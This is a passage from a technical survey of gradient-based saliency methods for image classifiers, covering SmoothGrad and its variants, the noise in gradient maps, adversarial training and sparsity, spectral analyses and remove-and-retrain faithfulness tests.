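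Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the weight-randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to RectGrad and found that its maps did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Kim and colleagues had argued that RectGrad is sensitive to the class because its maps changed when adversarial noise changed the prediction. But such noise alters activations throughout the network, so the maps could change without any contribution from the last layer.

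Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in most methods that modify backpropagation, and they proved why it occurs in LRP. If a rule passes back only positive contributions, each layer mixes the relevance like a weighted average. Suppose two classes start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each layer keeps 60% of the relevance in place and moves 40% across. After one layer they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after three they have (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were almost identical. The relevance converges more slowly in convolutional layers, and a finite γ keeps some negative contributions, which may be why Rao and colleagues still got good localisation from LRP.

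Negative contributions prevent this collapse but bring back the noise. LRP variants that gave them enough weight to stay sensitive to the class produced rather noisy maps. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), modified backpropagation methods can produce maps that are readable yet insensitive to the weights because the maps align with the input image. The plain gradient is noisy, but it depends on every layer.

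### From sharp bends to speckle

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the noise is a fact about the model. In their view, fine detail in an explanation map reflects sharp bends in the function the network computes, and smoothing removes that detail by explaining a different function.

Their argument links two Fourier spectra. The gradient's spatial spectrum describes how the map varies across the width and height of the image, and its high frequencies appear as speckle. The network's spectrum describes how the score varies with the pixel values, and its high frequencies correspond to sharp bends like the corners of the tent. Nobody can compute the network's spectrum directly, so they infer it from the map.

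The link relies on a theory of very wide networks, which approximates the trained score as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

For ReLU networks, the similarity function k resembles the Laplace kernel $e^{-|d|}$, which has a sharp peak where the difference d is zero, while the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ has a rounded peak. Suppose that along a row of pixels, the explained image starts darker than a training image and ends brighter. At the crossing, two neighbouring pixels might differ from the training image by −0.01 and +0.01. The slopes there are 0.99 and −0.99 for the Laplace kernel, but 0.02 and −0.02 for the Gaussian. The sharp peak therefore makes the map jump between neighbouring pixels. The power of the gradient at frequency ω is proportional to $\omega^2 |\hat{k}(\omega)|^2$, where $\hat{k}$ is the Fourier transform of k.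 This power falls only as $1/\omega^2$ for the Laplace kernel and far faster for the Gaussian.

The proof is weak because it applies the kernel to one pixel position at a time. If d is instead the Euclidean distance between whole images, the slope at a pixel is proportional to that pixel's difference divided by d. The slope then passes smoothly through zero at the crossing, even for the Laplace kernel. The theorem is therefore more useful for making predictions than for explaining real maps.

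To test the predictions, Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the roughness of a map e by its expected frequency, the average frequency in its normalised spatial spectrum $S_e$:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega \, S_e(\omega) \, d\omega$$

They then trained networks with SoftPlus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

SoftPlus is nearly a ReLU when β is large and bends more gradually when β is small. In the tent function, replacing the three ReLUs with SoftPlus units at β = 0.9 lowers the peak from 0.04 to about 0.0001 and the steepest slope from 4 to about 0.00003. A SoftPlus network could still produce a narrow tent, but only with enormous weights.

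The experiments used convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation, with ten training runs per setting, on three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On average, the expected frequency rose with β on all three. Most runs stopped at a fixed validation accuracy, between 60% and 80%, so that the networks performed equally well. When Mehrpanah and colleagues let training continue, the trend in the spectra was less clear and the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy, which suggests that some of the sharp bends help classification.

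Batch normalisation made the maps considerably rougher, and skip connections made them slightly rougher. Depth had little effect. The results for skip connections and depth differ from what shattering would lead us to expect, but shattering describes how gradients fluctuate from one input to another, not speckle within one map.

### The surrogate-function objection

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of the image gives the exact gradient of another function:

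$$E[\nabla f(\tilde{x})] = \nabla \tilde{f}(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = E[f(\tilde{x})]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly altered copy of x, and $\tilde{f}$ is the average score over such copies. Mehrpanah and colleagues call $\tilde{f}$ a surrogate. They object that its gradient explains the surrogate rather than the original model, and that nobody has checked the surrogate's behaviour or accuracy. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already raised a similar, practical objection that smoothing may hide a model's sensitivity to background features.

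They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, which also has a form in terms of frequencies:

$$G(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert^2 \, dx \;\propto\; \int \omega^2 \, \big| \hat{f}(\omega) - \hat{\tilde{f}}(\omega) \big|^2 \, d\omega$$

The factor ω² gives most weight to the high frequencies, which smoothing removes. For methods such as Grad-CAM, the surrogate is unknown, so the change in expected frequency, ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|, serves as a stand-in. The table gives EF and then ΔEF, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. The first two networks classify images from Imagenette, and ResNet50 classifies images from ImageNet.

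| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, β = 0.9 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.390, gap 0 | 0.202, gap 0 | 0.263, gap 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, gap 0.104 | 0.196, gap 0.005 | 0.247, gap 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396, gap 0.007 | 0.205, gap 0.003 | 0.253, gap 0.010 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.300, gap 0.090 | 0.202, gap 0.000 | 0.294, gap 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293, gap 0.097 | 0.177, gap 0.025 | 0.133, gap 0.130 |

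Changing the activation function made the plain gradient smoother than the SmoothGrad gradient of the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad as well removed almost no further noise. This is good evidence that much of the noise depends on the function the network has learned, but it doesn't show that the bends in the ReLU network's function influence its decisions.

The trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness follows largely from how the two are measured. For any method that lowers the expected frequency (EF), EF and the gap (ΔEF) add up to the EF of the plain gradient, as in 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390. A smoother map therefore always has a larger gap, and only a change to the network can lower both. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so using ΔEF to measure faithfulness assumes that the plain gradient is faithful to the model and cannot test whether it is.

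The stand-in also misses serious errors. Moving a map sideways leaves its spectrum unchanged, so a map that highlights the wrong side of the photograph can have no gap. In ResNet50, Guided Backprop gets a much smaller gap than Grad-CAM, even though the randomisation test showed that its maps don't reflect what the network learned. SmoothGrad doesn't need the stand-in, because its map is the surrogate's gradient, which we can subtract directly from the plain gradient.

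### Training networks with cleaner gradients

Adversarial training also makes the gradient less noisy, for reasons that can be seen in a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier can read the class from one clear pixel, whose value differs by 1 between the classes, or from 100 faint pixels, which differ by 0.2 each. A weight of 1 on the clear pixel separates the classes by 1, and so does a weight of 0.05 on every faint pixel. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, favours the faint pixels because their sum is 0.25 rather than 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.03 can shift the score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15 if the classifier uses the faint pixels, and by only 0.03 if it uses the clear one. Training against this attacker therefore favours the clear pixel, which gives a gradient map with a single bright point. The map with 100 faint points is equally correct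 for a classifier that uses the faint pixels.

In general, such an attacker can shift the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, written $\lVert \nabla f \rVert_1$, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They analyse a close relative of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from all the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, one that minimises

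$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha \, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where μ is the distribution of the images and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures complexity by the size of the weights the function needs. Equally good classifiers can thus have different gradients, and the training method determines which one a developer gets.

They also measured deep networks, using five ResNet18 training runs per setting on CIFAR-10 and published ResNet50 models for ImageNet. Training with a small ε kept accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training, made the gradients sparser and significantly reduced their average $\lVert \nabla f \rVert_1$. A scale-free measure of sparsity showed the same trend, so the maps were not just fainter. The theory would suggest that neither weight decay nor training against attackers with a limit on the total squared change increases sparsity, and neither did. Sparse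 maps can still be speckled, because sparsity does not depend on where the bright pixels are.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) checked whether sparser maps are also more faithful. The table compares plain gradients before and after adversarial training. Faithfulness is the score on a deletion test, where higher is better.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
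|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Sparsity | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Faithfulness | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but hardly changed their faithfulness. This fits the view that a noisy map describes an ordinary network about as well as a clean map describes a robust one. But when 65 graduate students rated the maps for sufficient information on a five-point scale, they gave those of ordinary networks 2.08 and those of adversarially trained networks 2.99.

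Bhusal and colleagues raised this rating to 3.33 by adding a layer that blurs the feature maps during adversarial training. The layer stays in the finished network, so the saliency map is the model's exact gradient and the surrogate-function objection does not apply. However, the developer must train and use a different model.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) finds that robust networks have clearer saliency maps, whatever made them robust. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds that adversarial training moves the gradients closer to the patterns found in real images. Evidence on adding random noise to the training images is mixed. Smilkov and colleagues saw sharper maps, while Mehrpanah and colleagues found a negligible effect on the spectrum.

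### Which predictions have held up?

Changing how a model is trained can make its gradients cleaner, which shows that the noise depends on the model. But this is consistent with both readings, because a function with fewer wiggles has a steadier gradient whether or not the wiggles affected any decision. Four other results distinguish the readings better.

| Test | Artefact reading predicts | Faithful reading predicts | Result |
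|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's response from only the coarse part of the gradient | Little loss | Clear loss | Little loss for the changes that Muzellec and colleagues tried |
| Remove the grid from the map and repeat the deletion test | Better score | Worse score | Worse for Herdt and colleagues, but the test favours scattered maps |
| Change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates | Little effect | Large effect | Steps of 0.01 per pixel gave Kim and colleagues adversarial examples |
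| Train a network to be less sensitive | No loss of accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Little loss for small ε, 10 to 26 points in the tests of Bhusal and colleagues |

Adversarial examples are hard to explain if the noise is purely an artefact of the method. One step along the gradient can change the predicted class, so the gradient as a whole can remain informative well beyond a minute change to the image. However, the step follows the coarse and fine parts of the gradient together, and ordinary photographs rarely differ from each other by such a pattern. A speckled map can therefore show correctly what would change the score but explain poorly why this photograph received its label.

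Kim and colleagues' random patch would allow a more direct test. One could replace the patch with new random values, in steps from barely visible to full strength, and compare each change in the logit with the change predicted from the gradient. If the predictions were still accurate at full strength, the attribution inside the patch would reflect a fact about the network. If they failed after the smallest steps, the attribution would be an artefact, and the size of the change at which they failed would indicate how wide a neighbourhood an averaging method needs to cover.

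## What does SmoothGrad compute?

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a neighbourhood of the image, and its noise level sets how wide that neighbourhood is. The idea came from the sharp swings that Smilkov and colleagues had seen in one pixel's derivatives between images that look identical. If the derivative at a single point is that erratic, they reasoned, a local average should mean more. Nobody can compute that average exactly for an input with more than 100,000 colour values, so they estimate it from n random samples:

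$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise to every colour value in the image and computes the gradient of the logit for class c on the noisy copy. It does this n times and averages the gradients. The network stays unchanged, and a map takes n backward passes instead of one. The same procedure works for other attribution methods, for example by averaging Integrated Gradients maps instead of gradients.

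### Settings and evidence

Smilkov and colleagues state σ as a percentage of the difference between the largest and smallest values in the image. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they recommend 10% to 20%, which seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the image. They judged this by eye on photographs of gazelles and warn that the best level varies from image to image. They found that more samples made the maps smoother, with little change beyond 50.

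The gradient swings that motivated SmoothGrad occurred within a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.01. If pixel values span a range of 1, the recommended noise is ten to twenty times as large.

The paper's evidence is entirely visual because there was no correct map to compare with. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning that they highlighted the object and not the background. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov and colleagues subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best. In both comparisons, a map counts as better if it agrees with what a person sees in the image, so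 the comparisons measure plausibility but not faithfulness.

Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps by training two networks on noisy images: Inception and a small classifier of handwritten MNIST digits. Applying SmoothGrad afterwards made the maps cleaner still. Smilkov and colleagues concede that SmoothGrad may work for a reason other than the one they propose, for instance because noise affects some textures more than others.

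### The average is the gradient of a smoothed score

The surrogate-function objection in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* relies on an identity, that the average gradient is the gradient of the average score. For SmoothGrad, the average score is $\tilde{f}(x) = E[f(x + \varepsilon)]$, the convolution of the logit f with a Gaussian. To prove the identity, increase pixel i by a small amount h and use the same noise before and after:

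$$\frac{\tilde{f}(x + h e_i) - \tilde{f}(x)}{h} = E\left[ \frac{f(x + \varepsilon + h e_i) - f(x + \varepsilon)}{h} \right]$$

Here $e_i$ is the image with a 1 at pixel i and zeros elsewhere. As h shrinks, the fraction on the right approaches the partial derivative of f at the noisy copy. The only exceptions are copies that land exactly on a point where a ReLU switches, and these have probability zero. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so the fraction can never exceed the steepest slope among them. This bound allows us to take the limit inside the average, which gives

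$$\nabla \tilde{f}(x) = E[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

SmoothGrad is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed score. The proof requires f to be continuous, as ReLU networks are. A step function has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its average gradient is zero even though the smoothed step rises.

Integration by parts turns the same quantity into an average of scores:

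$$\nabla \tilde{f}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} E[\varepsilon \, f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

This is also the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the scores of the noisy copies. A pixel gets a positive value if the copies in which it is brighter tend to score higher. The plain gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while SmoothGrad describes the overall trend when all pixels vary by about σ at once.

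The path sum for ReLU networks shows where the smoothing comes from. Noise on the image leaves the path weights alone and affects only which paths are active:

$$E[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)] = \sum_\alpha W_\alpha \, \Pr[\text{path } \alpha \text{ is active at } x + \varepsilon]$$

A path that is active for 30% of the noisy copies contributes 30% of its weight. As the image changes, this contribution changes gradually, whereas in the plain gradient it would appear or vanish abruptly.

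SmoothGrad therefore keeps any gradient pattern that is the same in every noisy copy. For a linear classifier, it returns the weight vector, including its speckle. The grid from a strided convolution can survive for the same reason. The scatter from max-pooling is easier to remove. Suppose the two largest values in a window are 3 and 2.9, and the noise shifts each independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first remains larger in 76% of the copies, so on average the two positions receive 0.76 and 0.24 of the gradient instead of 1 and 0. The surviving spatial patterns may explain why FORGrad, which filters out fine detail within a map, still raised SmoothGrad's faithfulness score.

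### How much noise remains after 50 samples?

Take a score that depends on one pixel and has a steady trend with a small ripple on top:

$$f(x) = x + 0.02 \sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(100x)$$

The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.02, but it makes the slope, 1 + 2 cos(100x), swing between −1 and 3. Averaging a cosine of frequency w over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by $\exp(-\sigma^2 w^2/2)$. For σ = 0.03 and w = 100, this factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, so the exact smoothed slope is 1 + 0.022 cos(100x), which stays within 0.022 of the trend's slope of 1.

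Computing the exact slope would require infinitely many samples. The slope at a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the average slope over n copies has a standard error of about 1.41/√n.

| Samples | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 4,000 | 0.022 |

After 50 samples, the sampling error is still nine times as large as the ripple left in the exact average. Doubling the number of samples lowers the error only from 0.20 to 0.14, which is easy to miss by eye. A map that seems to have settled after 50 samples may therefore still contain a good deal of sampling error, which would look like grain because it differs from pixel to pixel.

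The tent function behaves similarly. With the steady trend added, its raw slope at x = 0.515 is −3, and the exact smoothed slope for σ = 0.03 is 0.97. In this case, averaging recovers the trend, which can't be seen from the raw slope.

### What the choice of σ selects

Ripples of other frequencies survive to different degrees. Fourier analysis writes a score as a sum of waves A sin(wx), where w measures how quickly the score wavers as a pixel gets brighter. (This is a different frequency from that of a pattern across the image.) Taking the gradient multiplies the amplitude of each wave by w, which favours fast waves, and the Gaussian then suppresses them:

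$$\text{amplitude in the smoothed gradient} = A \, w \, e^{-\sigma^2 w^2 / 2}$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to w is proportional to 1 − σ²w², so the expression peaks at w = 1/σ. Much slower waves contribute little because their slopes are small, and much faster ones because they cancel. Engineers call this a band-pass filter, and σ sets its band.

The choice can decide which pixel appears most important. Suppose a score depends on three pixels a, b and c, all currently at zero:

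$$f = 0.02 \sin(100a) + 0.02 \sin(20b) + 0.3c$$

| σ | Pixel a (fast ripple) | Pixel b (slow ripple) | Pixel c (steady trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Each pixel ranks first at some noise level, although the network and the image stay the same. The values at each of the four noise levels are correct slopes of a differently smoothed score. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe the gradient as a high-pass filter, the noise as a low-pass filter and the two together as a band-pass filter. They warn that people are tempted to adjust the noise until the map shows what they expect, and that a map from a single band can mislead.

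With many pixels, the suppression depends on all of them together. For a wave $A \sin(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_D x_D)$, pixel i receives an amplitude of

$$A \, w_i \, e^{-\sigma^2 (w_1^2 + \dots + w_D^2)/2}$$

If 10,000 pixels each have $w_i = 1$, the combined frequency is √10,000 = 100, and noise of σ = 0.03 reduces the wave to 1% of its original amplitude. The same noise would barely change a wave with $w_i = 1$ in only one of these pixels. Even moderate noise can therefore erase a dependence that is spread over many pixels.

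### Averaging absolute values or squares

Taking absolute values before averaging gives a different saliency map from taking them after. Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of signed derivatives. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, where an object may be darker or brighter than its background, but that the sign is informative for MNIST, where the digits are always white. Sarpong and Commey instead define SmoothGrad with absolute values taken before averaging, and point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

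The ripple 0.02 sin(100x) shows why. Its slope is 2 cos(100x), whose average absolute value is 1.27. A function with a slope of 1.27 everywhere would climb steadily, but this score stays between −0.02 and 0.02, and smoothing only flattens it. The identity depends on positive and negative slopes cancelling, and taking absolute values prevents that.

Two variants are designed to stop derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies. The next table compares the methods for four ways a score might depend on a pixel x that is currently zero, with σ = 0.03 and unlimited samples.

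| Score | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Average absolute value | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 sin(100x) | 2 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 2 | 2 |
| x + 0.02 sin(100x) | 3 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 3.04 | 2 |
| −20x² | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

VarGrad gives no credit at all to a pixel with a perfectly steady effect. It measures how much the gradient fluctuates, which is the very thing SmoothGrad tries to remove. The squared version combines the two, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

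$$E[(\nabla f)^2] = (E[\nabla f])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\nabla f)$$

Where fluctuation dominates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad therefore produce nearly the same map.

The last row of the table is the best case for squaring. The pixel already has its ideal value, so any change lowers the score. Under symmetric noise, the upward and downward slopes cancel, and SmoothGrad gives the pixel zero even though the score depends on it. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the general point that averaging gradients under symmetric noise misses effects that are the same in both directions. They recommend squaring the gradients, which also did better than signed averages in their insertion and deletion tests. The drawback, shown in the second row, is that squaring also assigns importance to a ripple that hardly changes the score.

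Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that the band-pass argument holds for squares too. With frequency ω in cycles, where w = 2πω, and $S_f(\omega)$ for the strength of each frequency in the score, they write

$$E[(\nabla f)^2] \propto \int \omega^2 \, S_f(\omega) \, e^{-8\pi^2 \sigma^2 \omega^2} \, d\omega$$

A direct calculation contradicts this. For the ripple with w = 100 and σ = 0.03, the exponential equals e⁻¹⁸, which would almost eliminate the ripple's contribution. The actual mean square is A²w²/2 = 2, half its value without noise, and more noise does not lower it further. The derivation treats the product of the gradient and the noise density as a convolution, so it damps each wave as if positive and negative slopes could still cancel after squaring. The paper's examples show that SmoothGrad-Squared maps do change with σ, but a likelier reason is that wider noise samples gradients from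 more distant images.

The paper proposes two ways to avoid choosing σ by eye. The first picks the σ whose filter best matches the classifier's spectrum, but it depends on the faulty formula. The second, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over noise levels between 0 and 1. It does not need the formula, but the user still has to choose how to weight the noise levels.

### Noise on the weights

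In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) doubt that SmoothGrad works only by cancelling ripples. In their experiments, adding the recommended 10% to 20% noise significantly lowered classification accuracy, so some noisy copies must have crossed the boundary into another class. They suggest that SmoothGrad gets much of its signal from the steep slopes near that boundary.

The levelled-off function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how this could happen. It is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies land below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the smoothed slope is 0.02. With σ = 1, it is 0.16. The noise helps here only because it is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region, not because it removes any ripple.

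If the aim is to bring the image and the boundary together, one can also move the boundary. NoiseGrad keeps the image fixed and multiplies every weight of the network by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1. It then averages the maps of M such networks:

$$E_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} E(x, f(\cdot\,; W \cdot \eta_i)), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma_{NG}^2 I)$$

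Here E is any attribution method and W is the trained weights. When E is the plain gradient, NoiseGrad estimates the gradient of the average score of many networks with randomly altered weights. Its smoothing also comes from ReLUs that switch on or off. If none switched, the random factors along each path would average to 1 and leave the original gradient.

Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the network's accuracy loses 5% of its margin over chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%, accuracy would fall to 86%. This rule needs labelled images, but it adapts the noise level to the network. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each. Ten samples were enough in their experiments. With ten altered networks and ten noisy images, FusionGrad computes 100 gradients per map.

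The methods were tested on MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. The backgrounds carry no information about the digit, so a localisation test is fairer on these images than on ordinary photographs. The scores are averages over 256 images for ResNet-9, a small residual network.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Sparseness |
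|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Most of the gain in localisation came with SmoothGrad, and adding noise to the weights helped little. Noise on the weights made a much bigger difference to stability, where NoiseGrad's score was less than half of SmoothGrad's. Faithfulness hardly changed with SmoothGrad and rose by less than 0.03 with FusionGrad. In a separate comparison of six architectures, which scored how well the maps ranked pixels, SmoothGrad scored higher than the plain gradient on five and slightly lower on VGG16 (0.963 against 0.967). NoiseGrad scored 0.985 on VGG16. NoiseGrad takes more computation than SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels.

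### Keeping the noise within the pixel range

Gaussian noise can push a bright pixel past white or a dark one below black. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 1,000 ImageNet images with 20% noise and 50 samples. Every map used noisy copies with out-of-range values, which made up 12.62% of all pixel values. They call the probability of such values SmoothGrad's "inherent noise" and say it causes the speckle that remains no matter how many samples are used.

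Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, according to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min}, \; x_{\max} - x_i)}{\sqrt{2} \, \mathrm{erfinv}\big(\frac{1 + c}{2}\big)}$$

The function erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is 2.24. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the two methods compare as follows:

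| Pixel value | SmoothGrad: σ | SmoothGrad: out of range | AdaptGrad: σ | AdaptGrad: out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.09 | 1.25% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.02 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

For a fixed image, AdaptGrad still estimates the gradient of a smoothed score. But the noise levels depend on the image, so each image gets a differently smoothed version of the network, which makes maps of different images harder to compare. Pure black and pure white pixels get no noise, so for an image made only of such pixels, AdaptGrad would return the plain gradient. MNIST digits are close to this case, and AdaptGrad's scores on them nearly matched the plain gradient's. In a test of whether maps stay the same when the data shift by a constant, AdaptGrad scored 0.3480, the plain gradient 0.3483, and SmoothGrad 0.3625. Zhou and colleagues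 acknowledge that limiting each pixel's noise by its distance from the nearer end of the range may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map.

The AdaptGrad paper's main quantitative result on photographs is for sparseness, the degree to which a few pixels hold most of the attribution. For VGG16, sparseness was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad, and the order was the same for Inception v3 and ResNet50. AdaptGrad also gave sparser maps than SmoothGrad when combined with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and NoiseGrad. The paper describes such measures as indirect and reports no insertion, deletion or localisation test. Adversarial training can make maps sparser with almost no change in faithfulness, so these results are weak evidence that AdaptGrad's maps are more accurate.

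It is also uncertain whether out-of-range values cause the remaining speckle. Such values are unfamiliar to the network, but so is a photograph with 20% noise in every pixel, even if all the values are valid. The speckle left after 50 or 100 samples could also be sampling error, as in the sine example, where no value is out of range. Running SmoothGrad with several thousand samples would make the sampling error negligible and show how much speckle remains.

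### Does the noise have to be Gaussian?

The same four researchers put these methods into one mathematical framework. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, start from mollification, the smoothing of a function by convolving it with a narrow bump, or kernel, φ. They estimate the smoothed gradient from N random shifts $t_i$, drawn from a distribution with density p:

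$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\nabla f(x - t_i) \, \varphi(t_i)}{p(t_i)}$$

The kernel φ determines what the sum converges to, while the sampling density p affects only how fast it converges. SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian for both, so φ/p equals 1. NoiseGrad smooths over the weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad smooths over both. A better p could in principle reduce the number of samples needed, which the paper leaves to future work. But φ/p is a product with one factor per pixel value, so a few samples would dominate the sum unless p were almost identical to φ.

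Although its title refers to an axiomatisation, the paper does not derive a kernel from a list of desirable properties. Its definition of a kernel requires φ to be zero outside a bounded region, but the Gaussian and three of the paper's four proposed alternatives do not satisfy this. This is harmless for the Gaussian, because the earlier proof does not need that condition. It matters more for the "Poisson" kernel $1/(\pi(1 + x^2))$, which has such heavy tails that the average of a steadily rising score does not exist. The average gradient still exists, but it is no longer the gradient of an average score.

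The rectangular kernel weights all shifts up to a fixed size equally and excludes larger ones, but it filters less cleanly than a Gaussian. With the same standard deviation of 0.03, it turns the slope of the sine example into about 1 − 0.34 cos(100x). The ripple is about fifteen times as strong as with a Gaussian and has the opposite sign, so the smoothed slope is lowest where the raw slope is highest. Integrated Gradients also weights all points on its line equally, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the sign of its average gradient can change with the length of the line.

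Zhou and colleagues tested the five kernels with noise on the image, on the weights and on both. For noise on the image, the results on ImageNet were:

| Kernel | Localisation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 0.641 | 0.559 |
| Gaussian (SmoothGrad) | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| Rectangular | 0.693 | 0.518 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.692 | 0.520 |
| Sigmoid | 0.692 | 0.520 |
| Poisson | 0.675 | 0.508 |

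Every kernel localised better than the plain gradient, and the Gaussian did best. The four kernels other than Poisson differ by barely 0.01, so smoothing affects localisation far more than the exact shape of the noise does.

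## Do smoothed maps show what the model uses?

SmoothGrad's better localisation does not show whether its maps are faithful. Other tests check more directly whether the pixels a smoothed map highlights matter to the prediction, and SmoothGrad's results on them range from worse than random guessing to a clear improvement. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ranked the pixels and how large a change they used the map to predict.

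### Removing pixels and retraining

The main weakness of an ordinary deletion test is that the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. Retraining on those images avoids this problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this procedure ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a trained ResNet-50 to compute a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean of each colour channel, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better map should make the new networks lose more accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested RectGrad in much the same way.

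Removing 90% of pixels at random cut the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in the ordinary test, which skips retraining, therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

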